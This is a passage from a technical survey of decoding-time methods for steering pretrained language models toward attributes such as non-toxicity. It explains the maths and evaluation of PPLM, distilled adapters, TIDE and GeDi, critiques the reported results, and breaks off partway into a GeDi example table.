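# Steering pretrained language models toward chosen attributes at decoding time, from PPLM to DExperts

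## The problem of steering a finished language model

A language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, drawing each piece at random according to probabilities it computes. Controlled text generation is the task of making such a model write text with a chosen property, or attribute, such as a positive tone, a given topic or an absence of insults. The obvious way is to train the model for it, but between 2019 and 2022 several research groups tried methods that required less training. They left the pretrained model (the base model) unchanged and intervened only while it was writing, a stage known as decoding. Detoxification, which means keeping rude and abusive language out of the output, became the standard test of these methods, and tests of sentiment and topic were nearly as common. Most of the work used GPT-2, a family of models with between 124 million and 1.5 billion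 parameters that OpenAI released in 2019.

### From logits to text

GPT-2 works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words, from a fixed list of 50,257. A user supplies a prompt and the model writes a continuation. At each step the network takes in all the text so far and gives every token on the list a number, its logit, which can have any size and either sign. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

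p(w | s) = exp(z(w)) / Σ exp(z(v))

Here s is the text so far, w is a candidate for the next token, and z(w) is its logit. The sum runs over every token v on the list. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole text, p(x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it.

For example, suppose the prompt is "My new neighbour is" and only three words can come next: a kind one ("lovely") with a logit of 1.61, a neutral one ("tall") with 1.10 and an insulting one ("stupid") with 0.69. The exponentials of these logits are roughly 5, 3 and 2, so the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and sampling produces the insult about one time in five.

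Programs usually adjust the distribution slightly before sampling from it. Dividing the logits by a temperature below 1 favours the likely tokens; at a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "stupid" falls from 0.2 to about 0.11. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.9. These methods take account of a token's probability but not its meaning. Top-k with k = 2 would remove "stupid" here, but would keep it after a prompt that made it the most likely word.

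Such prompts are not rare, because training adjusts a model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in the training text, whether that token belongs to an insult or a compliment. GPT-2's training text was about eight million web documents that Reddit users had linked to. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, ran a toxicity classifier over it and marked 4.3% of the documents, or about 340,000, as toxic, although OpenAI had already excluded offensive Reddit communities on a blocklist. A harmless opening can lead a model into similar text. Among the innocuous prompts that led every model they tested to produce toxic text, many contained an opening quotation mark or the first half of a stock phrase, such as "full of".

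### Measuring toxicity, fluency and diversity

Toxicity in this literature means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Nearly all the studies measured it with Perspective API, a commercial classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit that gives a text a score between 0 and 1. Gehman and colleagues sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt and computed two measures from the scores, both of which later papers adopted. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of a prompt's 25 scores, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more.

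A simplified example has two prompts with four continuations each. The first prompt's continuations score 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70, and the second's score 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45. The maxima are 0.70 and 0.45, so expected maximum toxicity is their mean, 0.575. Only the first prompt has a continuation scoring 0.5 or more, so toxicity probability is 0.5. The second prompt doesn't count toward toxicity probability, even though its average score is higher. Both measures depend on each prompt's worst continuation, so neither can fall as more continuations are drawn.

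That matters for reading the headline figures. On non-toxic prompts the smallest GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48. This does not mean that half of its texts were toxic. If every prompt carried the same risk, a rate of about 2.6% per continuation would be enough to produce at least one toxic text in 25 for 48% of prompts. (Real prompts differ in risk, so the true average rate must be somewhat higher.)

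Steering can also ruin the text, so the studies report two further numbers. One is perplexity, which measures how improbable the output is under a second language model. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a perplexity of 25 means that the geometric mean of the token probabilities was one in 25. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports a perplexity of 25.45 for unsteered GPT-2 Large, computed with the larger GPT-2 XL. Other papers used the older GPT to compute perplexity, and perplexities computed with different models are not comparable.

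Low perplexity, which is commonly taken as a sign of fluency, is only a rough guide to it. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) reports that human writing is on average less probable, token by token, than text from beam search, a procedure that searches for high-probability sequences, because people avoid stating the obvious. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) compared the closing couplets of Shakespeare's sonnets with machine-written ones and reported a perplexity of 334 for Shakespeare's and 44 for GPT-2's.

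The other number, Dist-n, measures diversity by dividing the number of distinct n-word sequences by the length of the text. "Very very very good" has two distinct words out of four, so its Dist-1 is 0.5. Low values suggest repetition. Text can score high and still be bad, since a random string of words would score close to 1.

### Conditioning on an attribute

The goal has an exact statement. Write a for the attribute, say "the finished text is not toxic". The base model supplies p(x), and what the user needs is p(x|a), the distribution of texts given that they have the attribute. The probability that a text turns up and has the attribute can be factored in two ways, as p(x) p(a|x) or as p(a) p(x|a). Setting these equal and dividing by p(a) gives Bayes' rule, and because p(a) is the same for every text, it reduces to

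p(x|a) ∝ p(x) p(a|x)

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, took this formula from earlier work on images and built their method, PPLM, around it. The formula is appealing because its two factors are separate. The first is the base model, which is expensive to train but already finished. The second is an attribute model, which can be any model, even a tiny one, that scores how likely a text is to have the attribute.

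The formula concerns finished texts, though, and the base model writes one token at a time. Applying the same algebra to the next token gives the rule that Yang and Klein start from:

p(w | s, a) ∝ p(w | s) p(a | s, w)

It is easy to misread the last factor. It is not a verdict on the words written so far. It is the probability that the completed text will have the attribute, given that it begins with s and w and that the base model writes the rest. Spelled out, it is a sum over every possible ending y:

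p(a | s, w) = Σ p(y | s, w) p(a | s, w, y)

When 20 tokens remain, there are about 10^94 possible endings, which is too many to sum over. Every method that adjusts next-token probabilities has to use an estimate of this sum instead.

The toy vocabulary shows what goes wrong when the estimate covers only the text so far. Suppose that texts beginning with "lovely" end up clean 90% of the time, those beginning with "tall" 60%, and those beginning with "stupid" 10%. The base model often continues "tall" with "and ugly", and it occasionally continues "stupid" with the fragments "ly generous", which makes "stupidly generous".

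| Next word | Base probability | After a ban on toxic words | Chance that the finished text is clean | Exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lovely | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.9 | 0.69 |
| tall | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.6 | 0.28 |
| stupid | 0.20 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.03 |

Without steering, the base model produces a toxic text 35% of the time. Banning the insulting word at this step, with no steering afterwards, only reduces this to 21%, because the ban raises the probabilities of "tall" and "lovely" alike, regardless of how often each leads to a toxic text. The exact rule slightly lowers the probability of "tall" and leaves a little for "stupid". Applied at every step, it would produce only clean texts, in the same relative proportions as the base model does.

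Rejection sampling gets the exact distribution without the sum by letting the base model write complete texts and discarding those that lack the attribute. It takes 1/p(a) drafts on average to get one acceptable text, which is practical for common attributes but impractical for rare ones. Human raters in Dathathri and colleagues' study found 11.1% of plain GPT-2 samples to be on a requested topic, so one on-topic text would take about nine drafts. In Yang and Klein's test, GPT-2 completed none of 154 couplets with correct metre, rhyme and sentence ending.

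Reranking limits computation by drawing a fixed number of samples and keeping the one that the attribute model scores best. Dathathri and colleagues found that it raised the share of on-topic outputs only from 11.1% to 15.8%, but the share with the right sentiment from 19.3% to 41.5%. They explain the difference by how often the base model produces the attribute unprompted, since it is fairly likely to write a negative sentence by chance but less likely to write a passage about space.

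### What existed in 2019

One solution was to train a model from the start to take the attribute as an input. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) did this at Salesforce with *CTRL*, a model with 1.63 billion parameters. They put a control code, a label such as Wikipedia, Horror or Reviews, at the front of every training sequence, so the model learned p(x | code) instead of p(x). This is usually called a class-conditional language model. The codes needed no human labelling because they mostly recorded where each text came from. Given the opening "A knife", the model wrote about a scream and a spider with the Horror code, and about a satisfied customer with a rating of 4.0 with the Reviews code. Other codes could set a review's star rating, and an invented web address could set a topic or a date.

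Training CTRL took 140 GB of text and about two weeks on 256 cores of Google's TPU chips, and anyone who needed an attribute outside its fifty-odd codes had to train again. A more basic limit was that most codes name a source of text rather than a quality. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), whose team included CTRL's two lead authors, conceded in *GeDi* that CTRL was less useful for controlling what not to write. Its sentiment codes came from Amazon reviews, and in their tests it struggled to set the tone of book-like prose. Gehman and colleagues measured a toxicity probability of 0.44 for CTRL with the Wikipedia code on non-toxic prompts, hardly better than GPT-2's 0.48. They got the same 0.44 from GPT-2 after further training on documents labelled toxic or non-toxic.

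Fine-tuning changes the weights of an existing model. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked people to pick the most positive of four continuations and trained a reward model on 5,000 such choices. They then used reinforcement learning to push a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 towards high reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Labellers preferred the result to the untuned model's text in 88% of comparisons. The method required two million training episodes and a separate copy of the whole model for each attribute. The labels were also noisy. On these four-way sentiment choices, the researchers agreed with the hired labellers 38% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. As models grew, the compute needed for retraining became the main argument for steering at decoding time. Liu and colleagues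 pointed out that most researchers could not fine-tune at all at the scale of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters.

Weighted decoding was the one older approach that left the model alone, and most of what followed descends from it. Ghazvininejad, Shi and colleagues (2017), in *Hafez*, used it in a poetry generator with sliders for style. At each step the program added a bonus or a penalty to every candidate word's log-probability:

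score(w) = log p(w | s) + Σ λ f(w)

Each f is a feature of the word, such as membership of a list of curse words or a sentiment value from a dictionary, and each λ is the weight the user gives it. A word the user banned got a weight of −5, which multiplies its probability by about 0.007 before renormalising. In the toy vocabulary, this lowers the probability of "stupid" from 0.2 to under 0.002. The reweighting takes almost no computation.

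Few attributes depend only on individual words. In *What makes a good conversation?*, See, Roller and colleagues (2019) tested weighted decoding, which gives words bonuses or penalties, in a chatbot. A bonus for question words could produce "Who? When? How?", and a penalty on them discouraged harmless statements like "I'm learning how to knit". When they rewarded rare words to make replies less bland, a modest weight turned a stock reply to a law student into one with a sensible follow-up question. A weight of 7 gave "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test", and a weight of 10 produced fragments of several languages. The weight at which replies stopped making sense varied between examples, so no single setting was safe for all of them. Toxicity doesn't depend only on particular words either. When Gehman and colleagues set the probability of every word on a list of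 profanities and slurs to zero, toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts fell only from 0.48 to 0.43.

*Learning to Write with Cooperative Discriminators* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2018) replaced the word lists with trained classifiers that score the whole text so far on properties such as repetition or relevance to the context. Most of these classifiers were trained on unfinished texts so that their scores would be meaningful partway through a passage. This comes much closer to the factor p(a | s, w), but every candidate word needs its own pass through the classifiers. The method keeps ten partial texts at each step and considers ten next words for each, for a total of a hundred candidates. Scoring GPT-2's full vocabulary this way would take about 50,000 passes for every token written.

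Dathathri and colleagues ran the older approaches against PPLM, with their own version of weighted decoding, and had human raters judge the samples.

| Method | On topic (%) | Right sentiment (%) | Perplexity, sentiment task | Fluency (1–5), sentiment task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unsteered | 11.1 | 19.3 | 42.1 | 3.54 |
| GPT-2 with reranking | 15.8 | 41.5 | 44.6 | 3.65 |
| CTRL | 50.0 | 76.7 | 37.4 | 3.54 |
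| Reinforcement learning (positive only) | not tested | 13.3 | 217.3 | 3.31 |
| Weighted decoding | 35.7 | 18.9 | 31.7 | 3.67 |

These figures come from the PPLM paper, which proposes a competing method. The raters also saw CTRL, reinforcement learning and weighted decoding each side by side with PPLM, so the percentages are not strictly comparable across rows. The reinforcement-learning result looks especially unreliable because an external classifier counted 77.8% of that model's samples as positive, while the raters counted only 13.3%. Ziegler and colleagues had also tuned the model on passages from novels, not on openings like "The potato". The weighted-decoding result is easier to believe. The method worked well for topics, which a list of words can capture, but not at all for sentiment.

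### Where the methods intervene

The methods that followed kept the base model's weights fixed, and they differ mainly in where they intervene in generation. PPLM changes the activations, the intermediate numbers inside the network from which the logits are computed, so it needs full access to the model. GeDi, FUDGE, NADO and DExperts instead adjust the next-token probabilities, each with its own substitute for p(a | s, w), and most need access only to the base model's logits. COLD and related methods give the whole sequence a single score and revise it repeatedly. This lets the attribute model score a complete draft, which removes the sum over endings, but the program must process the entire text many times before it produces a finished one.

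## PPLM: changing the model's activations with classifier gradients

Before sampling each new token, PPLM adjusts some of the activations the base model has already computed for the text, so that the attribute model gives the text a better score. Dathathri and colleagues ran it on the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2. With the control strength set to zero, PPLM generates text exactly as GPT-2 does.

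### One decoding step

GPT-2 is a transformer, a network of stacked layers that each compute two vectors for every token, a key and a value. To process a new token, a layer compares it with the keys of the earlier tokens to compute a weight for each, then adds up their values using those weights. Keys and values don't change once computed, so programs cache them instead of recomputing them at every step. Earlier text affects later predictions only through this cache, written H. Dathathri and colleagues chose to edit H because a change to it can influence both the next token and the tokens after it.

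One step of PPLM goes as follows:

1. The base model processes the newest token with the cache H and produces its usual distribution p over the next token.
2. The attribute model computes log p(a|x), the log-probability that the text has the wanted attribute.
3. The program works backwards through the network to find the gradient of that score with respect to the cache. For every number in the cache, the gradient gives the rate at which the score would rise if that number rose slightly.
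4. The program adds a small multiple of the gradient to a correction ΔH, which starts at zero. It then repeats the scoring and the update with the corrected cache, making three updates in all for topics and ten for sentiment or toxicity.
5. The base model processes the newest token again, this time with H + ΔH, and produces a modified distribution p̃. The program blends p̃ with p and draws a token from the ten most likely.

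The update in the fourth step is

ΔH ← ΔH + α g / ‖g‖^γ, where g = ∇ log p(a | H + ΔH)

Here g is the gradient, ‖g‖ is its length, computed separately for each layer, and α is the control strength. The exponent γ controls how much the gradient's length affects the step's length. At γ = 1, the value used for sentiment and toxicity, every update has length α regardless of the gradient's length. Ten updates with α = 0.03 can therefore produce a correction no longer than 0.3 in any layer. PPLM's changes affect only the text being generated, whereas training uses the same kind of gradient to change a model's weights permanently.

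The procedure only approximates the formula behind it. Dathathri and colleagues modelled it on a Langevin sampler, which climbs a gradient, adds random noise, and accepts or rejects each move so that its samples follow a target distribution. PPLM's update only climbs towards a higher score, without the noise or the acceptance test, so nothing guarantees that the finished texts follow p(x|a).

### Attribute models and the soft token

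The simplest attribute model is a list of words, or bag of words. Its score is the logarithm of the total probability that the base model gives to the listed words as the next token:

log p(a|x) = log Σ p(w)

If the words on a list about space have a combined probability of 2%, the score is log 0.02, or about −3.9, and it rises towards zero as they become more likely. The score requires no training. Dathathri and colleagues made lists for seven topics, and the one for space had only 18 words. The score measures the chance that the next word is on the list, which is a crude substitute for the chance that the finished text is on topic.

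Steering with a word list works better than one might expect because it also makes words outside the list more likely. With the science list, the prompt "The issue focused" led to a passage about the meaning of life that mentioned a question and philosophers before it reached "laws", its first listed word. Editing the cache seems to move the model towards contexts where scientific vocabulary is likely, whereas weighted decoding can only promote the listed words. In a side-by-side comparison, raters judged 47.8% of PPLM's texts to be on topic, compared with 35.7% for weighted decoding. The advantage didn't hold for every topic. Weighted decoding scored 63.3% on legal texts, while PPLM scored 40.6% in a separate comparison.

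Steering sentiment requires a trained classifier. Dathathri and colleagues averaged the vectors from GPT-2's last layer over each text and trained a single linear layer to predict the text's label from the average. The linear layer has about a thousand parameters per attribute. Although they trained it on movie reviews, it could steer texts that began with "The potato" or "The lake".

A classifier like this should take account of the next token, but the program hasn't drawn one yet. It uses a soft token instead, an average of the vectors for all the words in the vocabulary, weighted by their current probabilities. In the toy vocabulary this is 0.5 of "lovely" plus 0.3 of "tall" plus 0.2 of "stupid". The program feeds the soft token into the network as if it were a word, scores the result and computes the gradient through it. A drawn token wouldn't work because the score has to change smoothly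 with the cache. A slight change to the cache changes the probabilities slightly, but a drawn token either stays the same or switches to another word. The soft token gives a biased estimate, since the score of the averaged vector generally differs from the average of the words' scores. Dathathri and colleagues accepted the bias because the standard alternatives would have converged more slowly.

Even with the soft token, the classifier's input extends only one token ahead. PPLM uses the classifier's prediction in place of p(a | s, w), the chance that the finished text will have the attribute. This is reasonable for tone, since a review that is positive halfway through will probably end that way. It is much less suitable for rhyme and metre, on which PPLM failed in Yang and Klein's tests.

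### Keeping the text readable

Many changes to the cache will raise a linear classifier's score, but most of them don't produce what a person would call positive writing. Dathathri and colleagues warn that unrestrained updates quickly lead to low-probability text that scores well on the classifier but no longer reads like language. They added two safeguards that keep the output close to the unmodified model's.

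One is a penalty on the KL divergence between the modified and unmodified distributions, which the program includes in the score before it takes the gradient. Its coefficient is 0.01. The other, geometric-mean fusion, comes after the updates. The program samples from

p̃(w)^c p(w)^(1−c) / β

where β makes the probabilities add up to 1. At c = 1 this is the modified distribution and at c = 0 it is plain GPT-2. Values between 0.8 and 0.95 worked well.

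An extreme case shows how strong these restraints are. Suppose the base model gives one word a probability of one in a million and is nearly certain of another, and the updates raise the unlikely word to one half. If the unlikely word is the only one on the topic list, the score rises by about 13. The KL divergence is about 6.2, so at a coefficient of 0.01 the penalty is only 0.06. Fusion with c = 0.9 has a larger effect, lowering the word's probability from 0.5 to 0.2. Neither would prevent a strong push toward the topic, so much of the restraint must also come from keeping the updates few and small. Dathathri and colleagues' ablation doesn't remove the two safeguards one at a time, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

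PPLM's samples show that the text degrades when the control strength is too high. With the prompt "The potato" and the science word list, a strength of 0.0001 gave an ordinary passage about an edible plant. At 0.01, the text cited researchers at Johns Hopkins University. At 0.03, one sample was readable and two collapsed into repetition. At 0.05, the text began repeating the word "experiment" after one sentence, and at 0.1 it did so within a few words.

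The word-list score causes the loops because it rewards a listed word at every step, although a passage on science needs one only now and then. To counter this, Dathathri and colleagues made the updates smaller at steps where a listed word was unlikely anyway, and they edited only the cache entries of the last five tokens. Stopping the updates after 20 tokens fixed both collapsed samples, since by then the passage was already about science and GPT-2 could continue it unaided.

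*Style Control for Schema-Guided Natural Language Generation* (2021) independently found the same fragility when trying to make automated assistants sound formal, positive, negative or empathetic. It applied PPLM to a small GPT-2 fine-tuned to turn facts, such as a restaurant's name and city, into sentences. PPLM wrote ungrammatical or looping text unless its settings were carefully tuned. After tuning, 32.5% of its outputs had the requested positive tone and 2.5% the requested negative tone. Weighted decoding with beam search reached 65.0% and 25.0%, with similar accuracy on the facts. Stronger PPLM settings improved the style scores but made the sentences significantly worse.

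This reverses the ranking in Dathathri and colleagues' sentiment test, where weighted decoding hardly worked. Differences between the tasks can explain part of the reversal. An assistant has to state particular facts in a short sentence, which leaves little room to change tone gradually, and one well-chosen adjective can be enough to set the tone. The version of weighted decoding also differed. It scored each candidate word by itself because scoring the whole sentence had proved too weak.

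### What the gradients and the reranking each contributed

PPLM as published also uses reranking. It generates ten texts, discards those that are too repetitive, and keeps those the attribute model scores best. To separate the effect of reranking from that of the gradient updates, Dathathri and colleagues compared plain GPT-2, GPT-2 with reranking, gradient updates with a single sample, and gradient updates with reranking. Three raters judged each pair of texts, marking one, both or neither as having the attribute, and the majority decided.

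| Variant | On topic (%) | Fluency, topic task (1–5) | Right sentiment (%) | Fluency, sentiment task (1–5) | Perplexity, sentiment task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11.1 | 3.60 | 19.3 | 3.54 | 42.1 |
| GPT-2 with reranking | 15.8 | 3.68 | 41.5 | 3.65 | 44.6 |
| Gradients only | 46.9 | 3.39 | 39.6 | 2.79 | 41.8 |
| Gradients with reranking | 51.7 | 3.52 | 73.7 | 3.29 | 46.6 |

For topics, the gradients did nearly all the work. Reranking added less than five points whether or not the program used gradients, and fluency fell only slightly. With both techniques the topics ranged from 27.2% for military texts to 69.4% for politics. (For gradients alone, the appendix lists 4.7% for space and 5.8% for computers. These look like misprints, because the seven topics would then average 34%, while 44.7% and 57.8% would give exactly the published 46.9%.)

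The sentiment results are less favourable to the central idea. Reranking alone did as well as the gradients alone and didn't reduce fluency, whereas the gradients lowered rated fluency from 3.54 to 2.79. Perplexity was almost unchanged, at 42.1 for plain GPT-2 and 41.8 with gradients, so anyone relying on it alone would have concluded that the steering didn't harm fluency.

Plain GPT-2 wrote positive text only 3.7% of the time, and gradients raised this to 41.5%. They raised the share of negative text only from 34.8% to 37.8%, a difference well within the noise for 45 texts, and slightly lowered the share of clickbait, from 36.3% to 33.3%. So the gradients helped a great deal with positive sentiment, which the base model rarely produced, but hardly at all with the two attributes it already produced about a third of the time.

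Yet the combination beat reranking alone in all three cases. Reranking steered samples instead of ordinary ones raised the share of negative texts from 54.8% to 72.6% and clickbait from 48.9% to 60.7%. This may be because the gradients make the samples more varied, producing more strongly negative texts but also more broken ones, which reranking then removes. The partial recovery of fluency, from 2.79 to 3.29, fits this explanation. PPLM's best sentiment results require generating ten texts to get one, on top of the repeated passes for every token.

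Reranking was also stricter in the sentiment test, where it kept the best one of ten texts, than in the topic test, where it kept the best three of ten. This difference must account for some of the larger gain on sentiment.

The percentages also depended on which other texts the raters saw. On sentiment, PPLM scored 70.0% when compared with CTRL, which scored 76.7%, but only 61.1% when compared with weighted decoding. On topics, it scored 56.0% and CTRL scored 50.0%. Roughly matching a model trained from scratch was impressive for a single-layer classifier. Another reason to doubt the reinforcement-learning figure is that the appendix gives 26.7% for the same task, twice the 13.3% in the main table.

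### The detoxification test

To steer away from toxicity, Dathathri and colleagues trained a single-layer classifier on Jigsaw's labelled toxic comments and moved the cache down the classifier's gradient instead of up. They used no reranking in this test, so it measures the effect of the gradients alone. Four volunteers labelled each text as toxic or not.

Most of the prompts were adversarial triggers. Wallace and colleagues had shown in 2019 that an optimisation program could find short nonsense strings that made GPT-2 write racist text, and Dathathri and colleagues used the released code to produce ten of them. (Their text mentions nine, but the table lists ten, with 50 samples each.) Plain GPT-2 wrote toxic text in 318 of 500 samples, or 63.6%. With PPLM the number fell to 23, or 4.6%, a drop too large to be due to chance. The rate fell for every individual trigger, to 12% at most.

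Ordinary prompts gave a different result. Each of these was a single word naming a group of people.

| Prompt | GPT-2, toxic of 50 | PPLM, toxic of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| "Asians" | 5 (10%) | 3 (6%) |
| "Jews" | 6 (12%) | 2 (4%) |
| "Blacks" | 4 (8%) | 5 (10%) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The rate for "Blacks" rose from 8% to 10%, a difference of one text out of 50. The appendix gives a p-value of 0.36 for a decrease on this prompt, but since the rate increased, a one-sided test for a decrease should have given a value above 0.5. Across the three prompts, toxic texts fell from 15 to 10 out of 150. Dathathri and colleagues conclude that the method works well on both kinds of prompt, but they have too little data on ordinary prompts to show whether it does.

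The triggers may also have been unusually easy to defeat. An optimiser had tuned each string to exploit GPT-2's exact response, so almost any change to the cache might weaken its effect. The experiment didn't include a run with random changes of the same size, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from the toxicity classifier. The test therefore supports a narrow claim about attacks and provides little evidence about the accidental toxicity that a typical user would meet. Dathathri and colleagues also acknowledge that the method can be reversed to write toxic text on purpose.

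### Distilling PPLM into adapters

The repeated passes through the network make PPLM slow, and they nearly rule it out for chatbots, which have to answer while someone waits. In *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models* (2020), Madotto, Ishii and colleagues, a team that included two of PPLM's authors, applied PPLM to DialoGPT. This is a relative of GPT-2 that Microsoft had trained on 147 million Reddit conversations. On one consumer graphics card, PPLM took 148.5 seconds per token, so a ten-word reply would take around 25 minutes.

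Their solution was to run PPLM in advance and train a small network to imitate it. They had PPLM write replies with a given attribute to several hundred conversation openings. Then they inserted an adapter after each layer of DialoGPT. An adapter compresses the layer's output into a shorter vector, expands it again, and adds the result to the original output:

Adapter(o) = o + ReLU(LN(o) W₁) W₂

Here o is the layer's output, LN rescales it, W₁ and W₂ are the trained matrices that compress and expand it, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Madotto and colleagues kept DialoGPT's weights fixed and trained only these matrices, which add less than 1.5% to the model's parameters for each attribute. The adapted model took 0.123 seconds per token, about 1,200 times faster than PPLM.

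The adapters also scored better than PPLM, which they were trained to imitate. On conversations not seen in training, external classifiers found the requested attribute in 70.0% of the adapters' replies and 49.5% of PPLM's. For sport, the most clear-cut topic, the share was 27.9% for plain DialoGPT, 59.2% for PPLM and 83.1% for the adapter. Perplexity was 41.6 for the adapters, between DialoGPT's 39.6 and PPLM's 45.9. Human judges also rated the adapters as following the attribute more closely than PPLM, with no significant difference in how human the replies sounded.

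The adapters scored higher than PPLM even though they were trained on its replies, and Madotto and colleagues' reading of 200 replies suggests why. The adapters relied on a few stock words, such as "horrible" and "terrible" for negative replies and "beautiful" and "wonderful" for positive ones. Their Dist-1 was 0.17, compared with 0.24 for PPLM. Training on many PPLM replies seems to have taught the adapters what those replies had most in common, the vocabulary that classifiers recognise. The higher scores are real, but some of the gain comes from repetition. The topic scores should be discounted further, because the external classifier and the attribute model were trained on two parts of the same news dataset.

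DialoGPT was harder to steer towards negative replies than positive ones, and fewer combinations of step size and number of updates produced fluent negative replies. Its replies were cheerful even without steering, possibly because its developers had filtered toxic and unwanted conversations out of the training data. Plain GPT-2, by contrast, rarely produced positive text. In both models, the difficulty of steering seems to depend on what the base model already tends to produce, as well as on the attribute.

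With distillation, a user can no longer add an attribute just by writing a word list and running the program, because each attribute needs its own set of PPLM replies and its own training run. But the training needs no labelled conversations. Madotto and colleagues trained the attribute models on movie reviews, news articles and isolated sentences, and generated the dialogue with PPLM.

### Other places to intervene

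*Plug and Play Counterfactual Text Generation for Model Robustness* (Madaan, Bedathur and Saha, 2022) changes the last hidden vector, which the model turns into logits, instead of the cache. The method rewrites existing sentences to test other software, for example to check whether a sentiment classifier's output changes when a place name appears. It uses BART, a model trained to reconstruct its input. An attribute model pushes the reconstruction away from the original over about 100 gradient steps, while a KL penalty keeps the meaning close.

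The location of the change matters because the last step from hidden vector to logits is a matrix multiplication, W(h + Δh) = Wh + WΔh. A change to h therefore only adds a fixed amount to each logit and can't alter how the model processes the earlier text, as an edited cache can. Madaan and colleagues report fluent rewrites that keep the original content, though one of their showcase examples begins with the ungrammatical "Me have a group of lads in Brisbane".

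In *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) introduce TIDE, which changes the prompt's embeddings, the vectors that represent its words when they enter the model. TIDE needs only the finished continuation, a program that scores toxicity, and a way to submit altered embeddings, so it works without gradients, activations or logits from the network.

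TIDE estimates the gradient by trial. It adds random noise to the embeddings, lets the model write a continuation, and checks whether the toxicity score went up or down. After N such trials it computes

g = (1/N) Σ [Φ(X + μU) − Φ(X)] / μ · U

where X is the matrix of prompt embeddings, Φ(X) is the toxicity of the continuation that follows from it, U is the random noise in one trial, and μ is the size of the disturbance. Noise that made the text more toxic counts as an uphill direction, and the program takes a step the other way. It repeats this until the score falls below 0.5, and it pulls the embeddings back if they drift too far from the original.

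Because TIDE scores complete continuations, it isn't limited to looking one token ahead, as PPLM is. But its gradient estimate is very rough, because it tries only eight random directions at a time, while the embeddings of a ten-token prompt for GPT-2 Large contain 12,800 numbers. Saglam and Kalogerias suggest that an approximately right direction is enough. The changes to the embeddings were also small enough that converting them back into the nearest words recovered the original prompt every time.

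TIDE was tested on 1,199 of the hardest prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, with three continuations each and a temperature of 0.1. For GPT-2 Large, the average of each prompt's highest toxicity score fell from 0.591 to 0.156. The share of prompts with any toxic continuation fell from 63.9% to 0.3%, while perplexity rose from 4.13 to 5.53. TIDE took 4.4 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.6 seconds for RAD, a 2023 method that adjusts next-token probabilities with a trained reward model. At the more usual temperature of 1, with 25 continuations per prompt, the toxic share was zero, but perplexity nearly doubled, from 7.66 to 13.98.

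These toxicity figures are partly true by construction. TIDE uses Perspective API scores during its search and stops when the score drops below 0.5, and the evaluation uses the same API and cut-off. Saglam and Kalogerias acknowledge this and also score the same texts with a separate classifier, Detoxify. The comparison below uses the RAD setting whose perplexity was closest to TIDE's.

| Model | TIDE, maximum toxicity (Detoxify) | RAD, maximum toxicity (Detoxify) |
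|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.114 | 0.121 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.112 | 0.145 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.091 | 0.237 |

On GPT-2 Large, the two methods' toxicity scores differed by 0.053 under Perspective (0.156 and 0.209) but by only 0.007 under Detoxify. TIDE's lead also nearly vanished on Llama. It remained clear on Qwen, although the comparison at matching perplexity there used RAD's weakest setting. TIDE reduces toxicity by either measure and requires no training, but most of its apparent advantage on GPT-2 came from optimising the same score used to evaluate it.

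## GeDi: using a small conditional language model as a classifier

PPLM has to run several forward and backward passes through the base model for every token. GeDi, short for generative discriminator, changes only the base model's next-token probabilities, not its activations. Krause and colleagues introduced it in 2020, using a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 to guide the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL.

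### Classifying the whole vocabulary in two passes

An ordinary classifier would have to run about 50,000 times at each step to estimate p(a | s, w) for every candidate token.

A language model avoids this because it computes probabilities for all possible next tokens in a single pass. GeDi therefore uses a small class-conditional language model as its classifier, with control codes such as "positive" and "negative". The model can classify a text by how well it predicts it under each code. In a toy example from Krause and colleagues' blog post, the sentence "It was amazing, I loved it!" has a loss (the average negative log-probability per token) of 2.4 with the positive code and 2.9 with the negative one. The sentence is more probable given the positive code, so the model uses Bayes' rule to classify it as positive.

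During generation, the program runs the small model twice at each step, once with the code for the wanted class a and once with the code for the unwanted class ā. Write q for the small model's probabilities. The program already has q(s | a) and q(s | ā), the probabilities of the text so far, from earlier steps. Multiplying them by the new next-token probabilities gives q(s, w | a) and q(s, w | ā) for every token w, and Bayes' rule gives

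p(a | s, w) ≈ P(a) q(s, w | a) / [P(a) q(s, w | a) + P(ā) q(s, w | ā)]

P(a) and P(ā) are the prior probabilities of the two classes, which cancel if they are equal. After the two passes, only simple arithmetic remains for each token, and the whole procedure adds about 60% to GPT-2 XL's computing time. The program then samples in proportion to

p(w | s) · p(a | s, w)^ω

where p(w | s) comes from the base model and ω is the control strength.

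In the toy vocabulary, suppose the small model gives "lovely" a probability of 0.6 in texts of the wanted class and 0.2 in texts of the unwanted class. If the classes have equal priors and "lovely" is the first word, the posterior probability of the wanted class is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75.

| Next word | Base probability | Probability in wanted class | Probability in unwanted class | Posterior p(a given s, w) | Steered, ω = 1 | Steered, ω = 30 |
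|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
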